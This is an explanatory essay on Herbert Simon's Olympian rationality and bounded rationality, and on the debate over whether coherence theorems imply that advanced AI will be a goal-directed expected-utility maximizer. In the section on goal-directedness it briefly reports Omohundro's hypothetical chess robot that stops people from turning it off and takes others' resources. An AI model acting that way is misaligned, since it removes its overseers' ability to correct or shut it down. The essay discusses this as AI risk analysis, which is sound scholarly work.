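# Herbert Simon's "Olympian rationality" and whether advanced AI approaches it

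## What Simon meant by Olympian rationality

Olympian rationality is Herbert Simon's name for choice by an ideal agent who has a complete utility function, a full list of options and a probability for every outcome, and who picks the option with the highest expected utility. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for work on how organizations make decisions, and who helped found artificial intelligence. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw he wrote the Logic Theorist (1956), which proved theorems in logic and which some historians count as the first AI program. Simon held that no human chooses in the Olympian way. People who worry about AI have since argued over whether capable AI systems will come to behave as if they do.

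The name comes from Simon's *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), a short book based on the Harry Camp lectures he gave at Stanford University in 1982. In it, he compared several accounts of reasoning. The Olympian one is what economists and statisticians call subjective expected utility theory, "subjective" because the probabilities are the agent's own estimates. Simon admired the theory as mathematics, but Boris Smus's reading notes, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, summarize the model as God-like and unsuited to the human mind.

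### Expected utility and the four requirements

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. A lottery, in this theory, is any option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities, so putting a house on the market is a lottery as much as buying a ticket is. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

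EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an option, the sum runs over every outcome o, p(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent chooses a, and u(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a lottery with even odds of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility equals euros, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A second lottery with the same stakes but a two-in-three chance of losing has an expected utility of ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so an agent who cares only about money prefers the first. But utility need not equal money. Someone who needs their last €10 for the fare home might assign losing it a utility of −30. For that person, the first lottery has an expected utility of ½ × (−30) + ½ × 20 = −5, which is worse than not playing.

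The arithmetic is easy once the numbers are there. Simon's complaint concerned what an agent must already have before the arithmetic can begin. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, lists four requirements, following the book closely. Each asks a good deal of somebody who only wants to sell a house:

1. A well-defined utility function. The seller must place every way the sale could end on a single scale, counting the price, the date of the move and a possible quarrel with the buyer about the roof. If a month's delay matters to her, she must know what price would make up for it.
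2. A well-defined set of options. Accepting or refusing today's offer is only the start. She could hold an auction, let the house for a year or mend the roof first, and each of these is really a plan for all later days, with a reply ready for every offer that might come.
3. A consistent joint probability distribution over future events. "Joint" means that she needs probabilities for combinations of events as well as for each event alone. A rise in interest rates would lower the offers she gets and also the price of the house she hopes to buy.
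4. Maximization. She works out the expected utility of every plan and follows the plan with the highest.

Callebaut quotes Simon as saying that such a person "contemplates, in one comprehensive view, everything that lies before him". Simon had given much the same list almost thirty years earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). There he observed that a scheme assigning a definite value to each outcome has no room for unanticipated consequences and needs a complete ordering, in which any outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other.

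In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon works through the house sale for an ideal seller who wants the highest expected price. Each day she sets an acceptance price. She sells if an offer beats it. Otherwise, she keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets all her later prices optimally. If she has a deadline, she can therefore find every price by working backward from the last day.

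Suppose, for example, that she gets one offer on each of three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must take whatever comes on the third day. If she waits until then, she will get $15,000 on average. So on the second day she should refuse anything below $15,000, which makes her expected price from that point (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) ÷ 3 = $16,000. On the first day she should therefore refuse anything below $16,000, which means accepting only an offer of $18,000. Her expected price for the whole sale is (18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) ÷ 3, or about $16,667.

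This example depends on the assumption in the line that begins "suppose". As Simon pointed out, the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers for every day that matters. Even this is a simplified example, with only one thing to value and two options each day.

### Satisficing

Simon's alternative was bounded rationality, which is reasonable choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. According to Smus's notes on the book, such an agent needs three things. It needs a way to focus on one or a few problems at a time. It needs a way to generate options, since they aren't given to it. And it must be able to gather facts about its surroundings and draw inferences from them. The house seller, for example, thinks about the sale this month and leaves her pension for later. She thinks of mending the roof only after two visitors have complained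 about it, and she finds out how much the neighbours got for their house.

She also needs a rule for when to stop looking. Simon's rule was satisficing, a word that blends "satisfy" and "suffice". She searches until she finds an option that meets a set standard, then takes it. Simon borrowed the idea of this standard from psychologists, who called it an aspiration level. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he said that aspirations rise in surroundings that offer many good options and fall in harsher ones.

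So the bounded seller starts high, say at $18,000, without any theory of who will turn up. The first fortnight brings offers of $13,500 and $14,000, and she lowers her price to $16,000. After a week with no offers, she lowers it again to $15,000 and sells to the next visitor for $15,200. If the first fortnight had brought three offers of $17,900, she would have raised her price. She never estimates a probability. She could also have kept her price and widened the search by advertising in the next town. Simon thought that the more persistent an agent is, the more it adjusts by widening its search.

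A seller who accepts the first satisfactory offer may miss a higher one. Simon considered this objection in 1955, using the example of a seller who would find both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory but would presumably prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that she seldom has both offers in front of her, because they arrive in sequence and she must accept or refuse one before she sees the next. This is a fair point, but she may still lose money, since a buyer with $17,000 may have been a day away. Satisficing does not guarantee finding the best option, or even finding the same option twice.

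Satisficing also gave Simon a way to handle values that have no common measure. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige but have no way to convert one into another. To apply expected-utility theory, the person must give each job a single number. Simon proposed instead that the person set a separate threshold for each value and take a job that meets them all, without having to rank a sunny, badly paid job against a rainy, well-paid one.

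Economists replied by treating the effort of searching as one more cost and continuing to maximize. George Stigler did this in 1961 for buying a used car, where the buyer keeps looking until further search costs more than it can be expected to save. Simon did not dispute the mathematics, and said in the Nobel lecture that he had shown the same equivalence for the house sale. He objected that the buyer would have to know the marginal costs and returns of search, in a situation already too complicated to calculate. The economist Sidney Winter, whom Callebaut quotes, added that treating search as a cost only moves the difficulty back a stage, because working out how long to search itself takes information and time.

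I think of the regress argument as

 sound but narrow. It shows that a limited agent must at some point stop without having calculated that stopping was best. It does not show that the agent ends up far from the best result. Simon himself allowed that in the long run, choice with shifting aspirations might match optimal choice once the costs of search are counted. The ideal seller's acceptance price and the bounded seller's both fell as the days went by, and a neighbour who saw only the prices could not have told which of the two was calculating.

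### The intuitive and evolutionary accounts

The book contains two more accounts of how sensible behaviour comes about. In the intuitive one, emotion can interrupt a train of thought and turn the mind to something more urgent, as when a noise in the attic makes the seller stop thinking about the asking price. Smus reports no contradiction between this account and the other two. It mostly explains how a bounded mind comes to think about one thing rather than another, a question that doesn't arise for an agent who contemplates everything at once.

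The evolutionary account does not require deliberation. Selection keeps the creatures whose behaviour fits their surroundings, whether or not any of them weighed options. Simon doubted that selection would reach the optimum that calculation could not. As Callebaut relates, he stressed that new species create niches for still more species, so the optimum keeps changing, and he saw "no reason to think that we are near a stable equilibrium".

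### Two claims: people do not, and people could not

In his 1955 paper, Simon found a complete lack of evidence that, in human choices of any complexity, the computations of the classical theory "can be, or are in fact, performed". He was claiming both that people do not choose in the Olympian way and that they could not.

The paper's evidence that people do not choose this way was little more than introspection and what Simon called casual empiricism, and he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. Psychologists and economists later produced better evidence in a long series of experiments, starting in the mid-1960s, that challenged expected utility as a description of human choice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Descriptive Decision Theory*, 2017). Near the end of his life, Simon wrote in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science* (2000)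 that expected-utility maximization was rapidly disappearing as the core of the theory of human rationality.

Some economists, most prominently Milton Friedman, held that none of this mattered so long as markets moved as if people maximized. Simon replied in his Nobel lecture that market data could not settle whether people maximize. People buy less of a good when its price rises, as maximization predicts, but Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, had shown that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, predict this too. Behaviour that fits maximization is therefore weak evidence of maximizing, at least where other decision rules would produce the same behaviour.

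The claim that people could not achieve Olympian rationality rests on two kinds of obstacle, which Simon did not always distinguish. One is the number of possibilities to consider. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could cut the lines to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100 each.

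The other obstacle is that the inputs may not exist. As a student in 1934–35, Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The two managers kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. Simon concluded that they did not do this because "intellectually, they couldn't". A faster calculator would not have helped, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of supervision produced, and the managers did not agree on what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city and the other as a place where children played together with adult help.

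The historian of science Lorraine Daston, in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015), takes Simon to mean that optimization is impossible in principle, because information about the future and the power to compute both have intrinsic limits. That seems the right reading for problems of any substantial size. But the limit is always relative to the problem, and an agent can have Olympian rationality when the problem is small enough. Callebaut reports an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. Normal adults find noughts and crosses pointless because they can play it perfectly, but they still bother with chess because they can't play it perfectly.

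In 1955 Simon distinguished the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from the question of how its capabilities might grow, so that it could act more rationally as judged "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". The argument from the size of problems applies to any reasoner with finite means, whereas the finding that people do not maximize is about human psychology and does not carry over to other kinds of mind. In a letter of 2000, which Velupillai (2010) prints in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, Simon applied the argument to computers as well as people.

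### Reason as an instrument

Simon thought that even an agent with Olympian rationality could not work out what to want by reasoning. He wrote in the book that reason is wholly instrumental, so it cannot determine where we should go, and "at best it can tell us how to get there".

Simon argued that every conclusion needs premises, and that a conclusion about what to do needs both facts about the world and values to achieve. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes the passage in which he considered trying to prove those premises. The proof would need its own premises, including further values, and so on without end. The agent must therefore start from some value that it has not derived.

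Values can still be discussed. The house seller may want a high price only because she wants to live near her grandchildren, and she can learn by reasoning that holding out for the price will keep her away from them for another year. We can criticize a value in this way when it serves another value or when pursuing it gets in the way of another. But we cannot show from facts alone that she ought to care about her grandchildren.

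The Olympian model has the same gap because it takes the utility function as an input. Simon complained that the theory "says nothing about where they come from", meaning the facts and values that go into it. The four requirements specify only that an agent's values be complete and consistent. As Daston remarks, a utility function can accommodate any desire, however strange, provided the preferences are consistently ordered. An agent could meet all four requirements and care only about the number of bricks in the house.

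## The argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility, and Shah's objection

Simon's evidence that nobody maximizes expected utility came from people. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company trying to build self-improving AI, agreed about people, but in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) he predicted that the economists' rational agent would be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people". He reasoned that an agent that departs from expected-utility theory will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, and that a capable agent will find and remove such faults in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent* (2015) and *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019). It is usually called the coherence argument, where "coherent"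 means that an agent's preferences fit the theory.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each time strongly enough to pay one cent for the swap. It has an apple and a dollar. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and a cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and a cent, and after that an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent accepts both, and now has the apple it started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent, and it trades both for a cherry.

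The agent preferred what it got to what it gave up in every trade, yet it ended up paying a dollar for a cherry. Its trading was a dominated strategy, because it would have had the same cherry and 99 cents more if it had stopped after the first swap. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

In Omohundro's version, which involves no trader, someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in a circle, burning petrol. He also described a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this fault because few of the bird's ancestors had encountered a shiny bumper. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI, by contrast, would look for faults in how it would behave in situations it had not yet encountered.

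### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Circular preferences are only one way to depart from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit it. They proved that an agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
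2. Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader breaks this axiom.
3. Continuity. If the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, then a gamble between the apple and the cherry beats the banana when the apple is likely enough, and loses to it when the cherry is likely enough.
4. Independence. If the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a 30% chance of an apple to a 30% chance of a banana, so long as the other 70% is the same in both lotteries.

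The proof derives utilities from the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has no circular preferences and likes apples best and cherries least. We give the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry a utility of 0. To find the banana's utility, we offer the agent a choice between a banana and a gamble on the apple and the cherry, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. If that happens when the apple has a 60% chance, the banana's utility is 0.6. Independence allows us to replace the banana in any larger lottery with that 60% gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between an apple and a cherry. The chance of the apple is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

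The theorem establishes only that the agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, meaning that its choices match the ranking this arithmetic would give. The agent need not do the arithmetic itself.

### From the theorem to AI

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) separates the argument into two premises. The first is that an agent whose preferences violate any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not accept such a series. If both are true, the preferences of advanced AI satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer.

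The premise about sure losses fails for the continuity axiom. An agent that will not accept any risk of getting a cherry, however small, would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk and the same cent to remove a risk of one in a billion. Each payment buys a lower risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, even though its behavior looks foolish. Bales suggests either dropping continuity, which still leaves a formal theory, though a looser one, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the money pump argument for completeness too.

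Omohundro argued that an AI would come to avoid sure losses by improving itself. Bales puts more weight on the people and processes that produce AI. Developers work to make their systems competent, keep the ones that do well and use AI to improve the next generation, all of which should push against sure losses. But this pressure may not eliminate circular preferences. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Presumably, few people are in a position to exploit such a cycle, and someone who wants to cheat a company will usually find it easier to lie to it.

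An AI developer might likewise do better by teaching a system about fraud than by checking it for circular preferences. Omohundro (2009) allowed for this in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, where he said that a self-improving AI would have an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". With that condition, the argument supports a tendency towards coherence, which is strongest where incoherence is likely to cause losses and fixing it takes few resources.

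Yudkowsky's 2015 essay makes a weaker claim that fits this better. If people can easily see that a much more capable agent will incur a sure loss, the agent, or the process that produced it, could have seen this too and corrected the fault. So people should not expect to be able to predict any particular incoherence in such an agent. The agent may still have faults that nobody can find, or that are not worth correcting. A weak chess player likewise cannot predict a grandmaster's specific mistakes, although the grandmaster makes some.

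### Representable, goal-directed, Olympian

Even if the argument works and an AI can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, that does not make it Olympian in Simon's sense. The AI could pass every test of coherence and still be badly wrong about the world, because the argument does not require it to know all its options or have accurate beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. At that price it would lose 40 cents a ticket on average, but if all its bets reflect the same mistaken belief, nobody can guarantee it a loss. Similarly, a house seller who has never thought of holding an auction can still rank the plans she has thought of without going in a circle.

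It also doesn't follow that the AI is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about particular outcomes in the world. The fear of AI rests mostly on this property. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro described a chess-playing robot that tries to stop people from turning it off, because a robot that is off wins no more games. It also takes resources from others, since more computing power would help it win. These predictions depend on the robot having the goal of winning future games, and don't follow from its preferences not being circular.

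An agent can also have either goal-directedness or Olympian rationality without the other. A mouse looking for food is goal-directed but falls far short of Simon's four requirements. An agent that met all four could have a utility function that rewards it only for standing still.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the step from being representable to being goal-directed. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used a construction that others had found before him. Whatever an agent does, there is a utility function that its behaviour maximizes. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be the next action. Then define:

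U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, and no behaviour can score more.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it operates for three moments and could either twitch or fetch coffee at each one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven, the robot produces the history with the highest utility, so it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. We can also rank lotteries by their chance of producing three twitches, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms. Money pumps don't work on the robot either, because it twitches instead of trading when someone offers it a cherry for an apple and a cent.

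The same reasoning applies to the fruit trader. Bales points out that an agent that pays to trade one fruit for another and back may value each fruit differently at different times, so that it wants a cherry at noon, a banana at one o'clock and an apple at two. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more familiar example. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and back, and ends up where she started with less money. Nobody thinks the airline has used her as a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

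According to Shah, the theorem is still useful for working out how an agent should deal with uncertainty once it has a ranking of outcomes. But in a world where each action has a known result, there are no lotteries to rank, and the axioms require little more than that the ranking not go in circles. If an outcome is a whole history, any behaviour meets that requirement. The requirement is stricter if an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one time, because then the fruit trader is back where it began, only poorer. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. People also care about whether someone broke a promise on the way to a good result.

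Shah denied only that we can infer goals from intelligence by mathematics alone. He left open whether people would build goal-directed AI, which he treated as a separate question about what they want to build. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches. He expected an AI that maximizes an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. He also accepted that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, but he rejected the idea that every slightly wrong utility function is dangerous. For example, a function that gives a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe would lead only to a sore toe.

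### Theorems about agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, accepted Shah's logic but thought he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never meant to make. On her reading, the theorems show that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of agents that we already assume have goals.

The early texts support this reading. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one trying to accomplish some goal. Shah found the same assumption in the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro (2007), and in *The Basic AI Drives*. In his 2019 essay, Yudkowsky likewise starts from things the agent wants and asks what follows if it tries not to waste them.

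If Kosoy is right, the coherence argument survives, but it does not show whether advanced AI will have goals. Kosoy conceded that knowing that a goal-directed agent maximizes expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without limits on what the utility function can be. Kosoy still expected people to need goal-directed AI, because protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and the ability to make such plans is close to what "goal-directed" means.

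### Grace's case for a pressure towards goals

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, replied that Shah had asked for too much. His argument shows that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still matter by making some behaviours much more likely than others.

Her other point was that an agent is not coherent just because an outsider can excuse its sequence of actions. Suppose that an assistant AI buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for nothing that the $5 membership did not give her, because she cannot go to the morning classes. If the mechanism inside the assistant favours both saving money and getting a better membership, but weighs them differently from one choice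 to the next, then the assistant is wasting money by its own standards, even though an outsider could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. The assistant or its makers then have a reason to correct the weights, and the correction will change what it does.

Grace thought that such corrections usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of swaps. Once it has settled, it stops undoing its own work. But Grace did not know how strong this pressure is, and noted that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, an agent must be able to detect the fault and change its own preferences in order to correct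 itself, and the likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, since an agent that has lost three cents in three trades, each of which it liked, could instead conclude that losing three cents is good.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo broadly sided with Shah. In 2019 he pointed out that the axioms describe an agent's preferences at a single moment. A money pump takes time, so an agent that makes the full circle of trades might have changed its mind at each step without ever having circular preferences. In a comment under Grace's essay, he objected that nobody has said what the "preferences" inside a real agent are. Grace had suggested in a footnote that they are whatever tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others. This again defines preferences by behaviour, and Shah's construction applies to any behaviour.

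Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. Health points have some connection with real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a sound theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this but kept his objection about the liver. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to using utility functions to explain or design the inside of an AI. The gym example shows that we can sometimes recognize waste without a full theory of preferences, as long as we know something about what the system was trying to do.

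Shah and Grace ended up close to agreement in the same discussion. Shah accepted that pressure toward coherence could turn an agent with weak or conflicting goals into one with strong goals, though he did not know how powerful the effect would be. Grace accepted that this pressure probably does not act on something with no goals at all. There is still no proof that being intelligent leads to having any goals, but Shah said that on balance he expected a superintelligent AI to have them.

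### Training on outcomes

A recent comment under Shah's post gives a reason to expect an AI to have goals. In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI act, score the results and adjust the AI so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If they score the fruit trader on what it has at the end of the day, each trip round the circle costs it three cents and lowers its score, so training will weaken whatever made it go round. This is true whether the cause was a circular preference or a special fondness for having gone in circles. Training will also weaken the robot's twitching if its score depends on coffee.

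Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise. The claim that an AI cares about outcomes because its developers scored it on outcomes is about training, and is not part of any coherence theorem. Shah's point was that the argument needs a premise of this kind. This one has a good deal of support, since developers train AI models on results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

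Yet training on outcomes doesn't determine which outcomes an AI will care about, or how widely. The May 2026 post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* discusses today's chess programs, which choose only among legal moves. They play far better than any human, and they don't try to break out of the game, whereas Omohundro's robot would. But a chess program can't consider anything except chess, so it is weak evidence about an AI that can use a computer freely.

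The post therefore also describes an AI that trades shares. It does whatever a pure profit-maximizer would do when that is legal, and makes no trade when it isn't. This AI also maximizes a utility function, which assigns 1 to the action its rule prescribes and 0 to any other. Whether developers will build it or the pure profit-maximizer depends on how easy each is to train, how well each competes and how willing people are to deploy it. Many companies would rather deploy the law-abiding trader, but it is harder to train because developers can measure profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

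## Thornley's objection: avoiding losses without complete preferences

Shah objected that being representable as an expected-utility maximizer tells us little about an agent's goals. Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step, the claim that an agent must be representable this way to avoid losses. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others had written that theorems establish this claim. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them establishes it.

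Thornley denied a fairly weak claim, that any agent that isn't representable as an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however rare. Bales separated two premises, and Thornley was objecting to the one about which agents accept sure losses.

### What the theorems establish

Losses don't appear in either von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or Leonard Savage's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function. Savage's has the same form, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. For example, if an agent would rather win a dollar when it rains than when a fair coin lands heads, it gives rain a probability above one half.

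The Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for whoever accepts it, whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1. People whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability are safe from this. But the arguments restrict only beliefs, not preferences.

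The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. Suppose a weather forecast is right four days in five, and a man carries an umbrella only when it predicts sun. He gets wet on 80% of rainy days and carries the umbrella for nothing on 80% of dry ones. The opposite policy would cut both figures to 20%, so it dominates his. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. No probability of rain would make the man's policy best. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid domination.

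### Preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. This can seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent with two options has to pick something, and if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, it seems to be indifferent.

Thornley answered that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg, in which case it has a preferential gap between the two.

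No utility function can represent these preferences. If lacking a preference meant having equal utilities, the egg and the egg with a dollar would each have the same utility as the album, and so the same utility as each other. But the agent prefers the egg with the dollar. The person in Simon's example who could not convert climate into salary probably lacks a preference between some jobs in the same way.

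### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such agents in 1997. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and says the agent can later swap the album for the egg alone. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar, so it may accept the first offer. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may accept the second. It then has the egg but has lost the dollar, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

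The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it. The fruit trader preferred each new fruit to the last, so refusing a swap would have meant acting against a preference, but the egg's owner can refuse either swap without doing so.

Thornley proposed that an agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album will keep the album.

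Thornley also proved that following the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions. Its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. Suppose it can either stop with A or go on to a choice between B and C, where these now stand for any options:

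1. If the agent preferred A to both B and C, it would foresee this and stop. So if it goes on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A.
2. The policy can conflict with the agent's preferences only by ruling out the option it likes better. Suppose it prefers B to C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A.
3. By transitivity, C is then worse than A too.
4. Both options are now worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

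The proof extends to longer series of choices. An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming can still lose, but Thornley blamed such losses on its ignorance, not its preferences. This seems fair, since an agent with complete preferences can lose the same way. The house seller has complete preferences about money but still loses by taking $15,200 the day before a buyer arrives with $17,000.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

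The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms, gives a version of the money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to take the loss. This version relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up.

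By this principle, an agent holding the album may rationally swap it for the egg alone, because the dollar it once had no longer counts. Yet the two swaps together are irrational. Gustafsson assumes that any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. He concludes that rationality requires an agent to keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A-minus. He then builds a money pump that an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape only by violating this requirement.

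Thornley's policy violates separability, because an agent following it has to remember what it turned down. Gustafsson might call that irrational, but his conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do. Separability supports that prediction only if AI systems actually choose that way. An agent that remembers the dollar and keeps the album loses nothing, so neither the agent nor its developers would have a loss to correct.

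Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume complete preferences. Without that assumption, they don't work as they stand, although a trader can still exploit strictly circular preferences like the fruit trader's.

Before Thornley, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. This stops the pump above at the first swap. But suppose the agent has only the egg, and the trader offers the album for it now and, if the agent accepts, the egg plus a dollar for the album later. Under Wentworth's policy, the agent refuses the album and never gets the dollar. Thornley's policy, as first worded, doesn't prevent this either, because it considers only options the agent has already turned down. In a later discussion, Thornley proposed a broader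 policy, the Caprice Rule. Under it, the agent rules out any series of trades whose result is worse than that of another available series, and picks arbitrarily among the rest.

### The exchange with Shah

Shah agreed that completeness was doubtful but rejected the claim in Thornley's title. In the comments, he offered a small theorem about an agent that can name the sum it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can take money from the agent by leading it through a series of worlds and back to the first, then it has no circular preferences, because any circular preference would let someone do this.

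Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out circles is much less than showing that the agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. The rest of the dispute was mostly about the meaning of "coherence theorem", which Thornley used for a theorem that derives expected utility from the absence of dominated strategies with no further conditions. Shah found this definition odd, because people usually leave out some of a theorem's conditions when they state it in English.

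They agreed on a version that restores the condition: if an agent has complete preferences and follows no dominated strategy, it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. They also agreed on Shah's earlier point that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument for goal-directedness.

Another commenter thought completeness was reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful AI that had incomplete preferences and did not seem stupid. Thornley was already working on an answer about shutdown.

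### Would the gaps close?

Even if gaps in its preferences cause no losses, an agent might do better without them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that it would, reversing Wentworth's earlier view. Their example is two people who must share a pizza, each with a veto over any change. Giving every member a veto leaves gaps in a group's preferences, whereas majority voting made the preferences of Bales's company board circular.

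John rates anchovy 1 out of 3, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only moves on offer, they are stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

So they sign a contract. Suppose they expect ten chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and thirty to move from anchovy to pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and a random draw gives David a one-in-three chance of losing his. On average they make ten moves of each kind, so they eat anchovy as often as before and ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which is better for both. Wentworth and Lorell inferred that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to complete them, and saw this as bad news for anyone hoping to use gaps to make AI safe.

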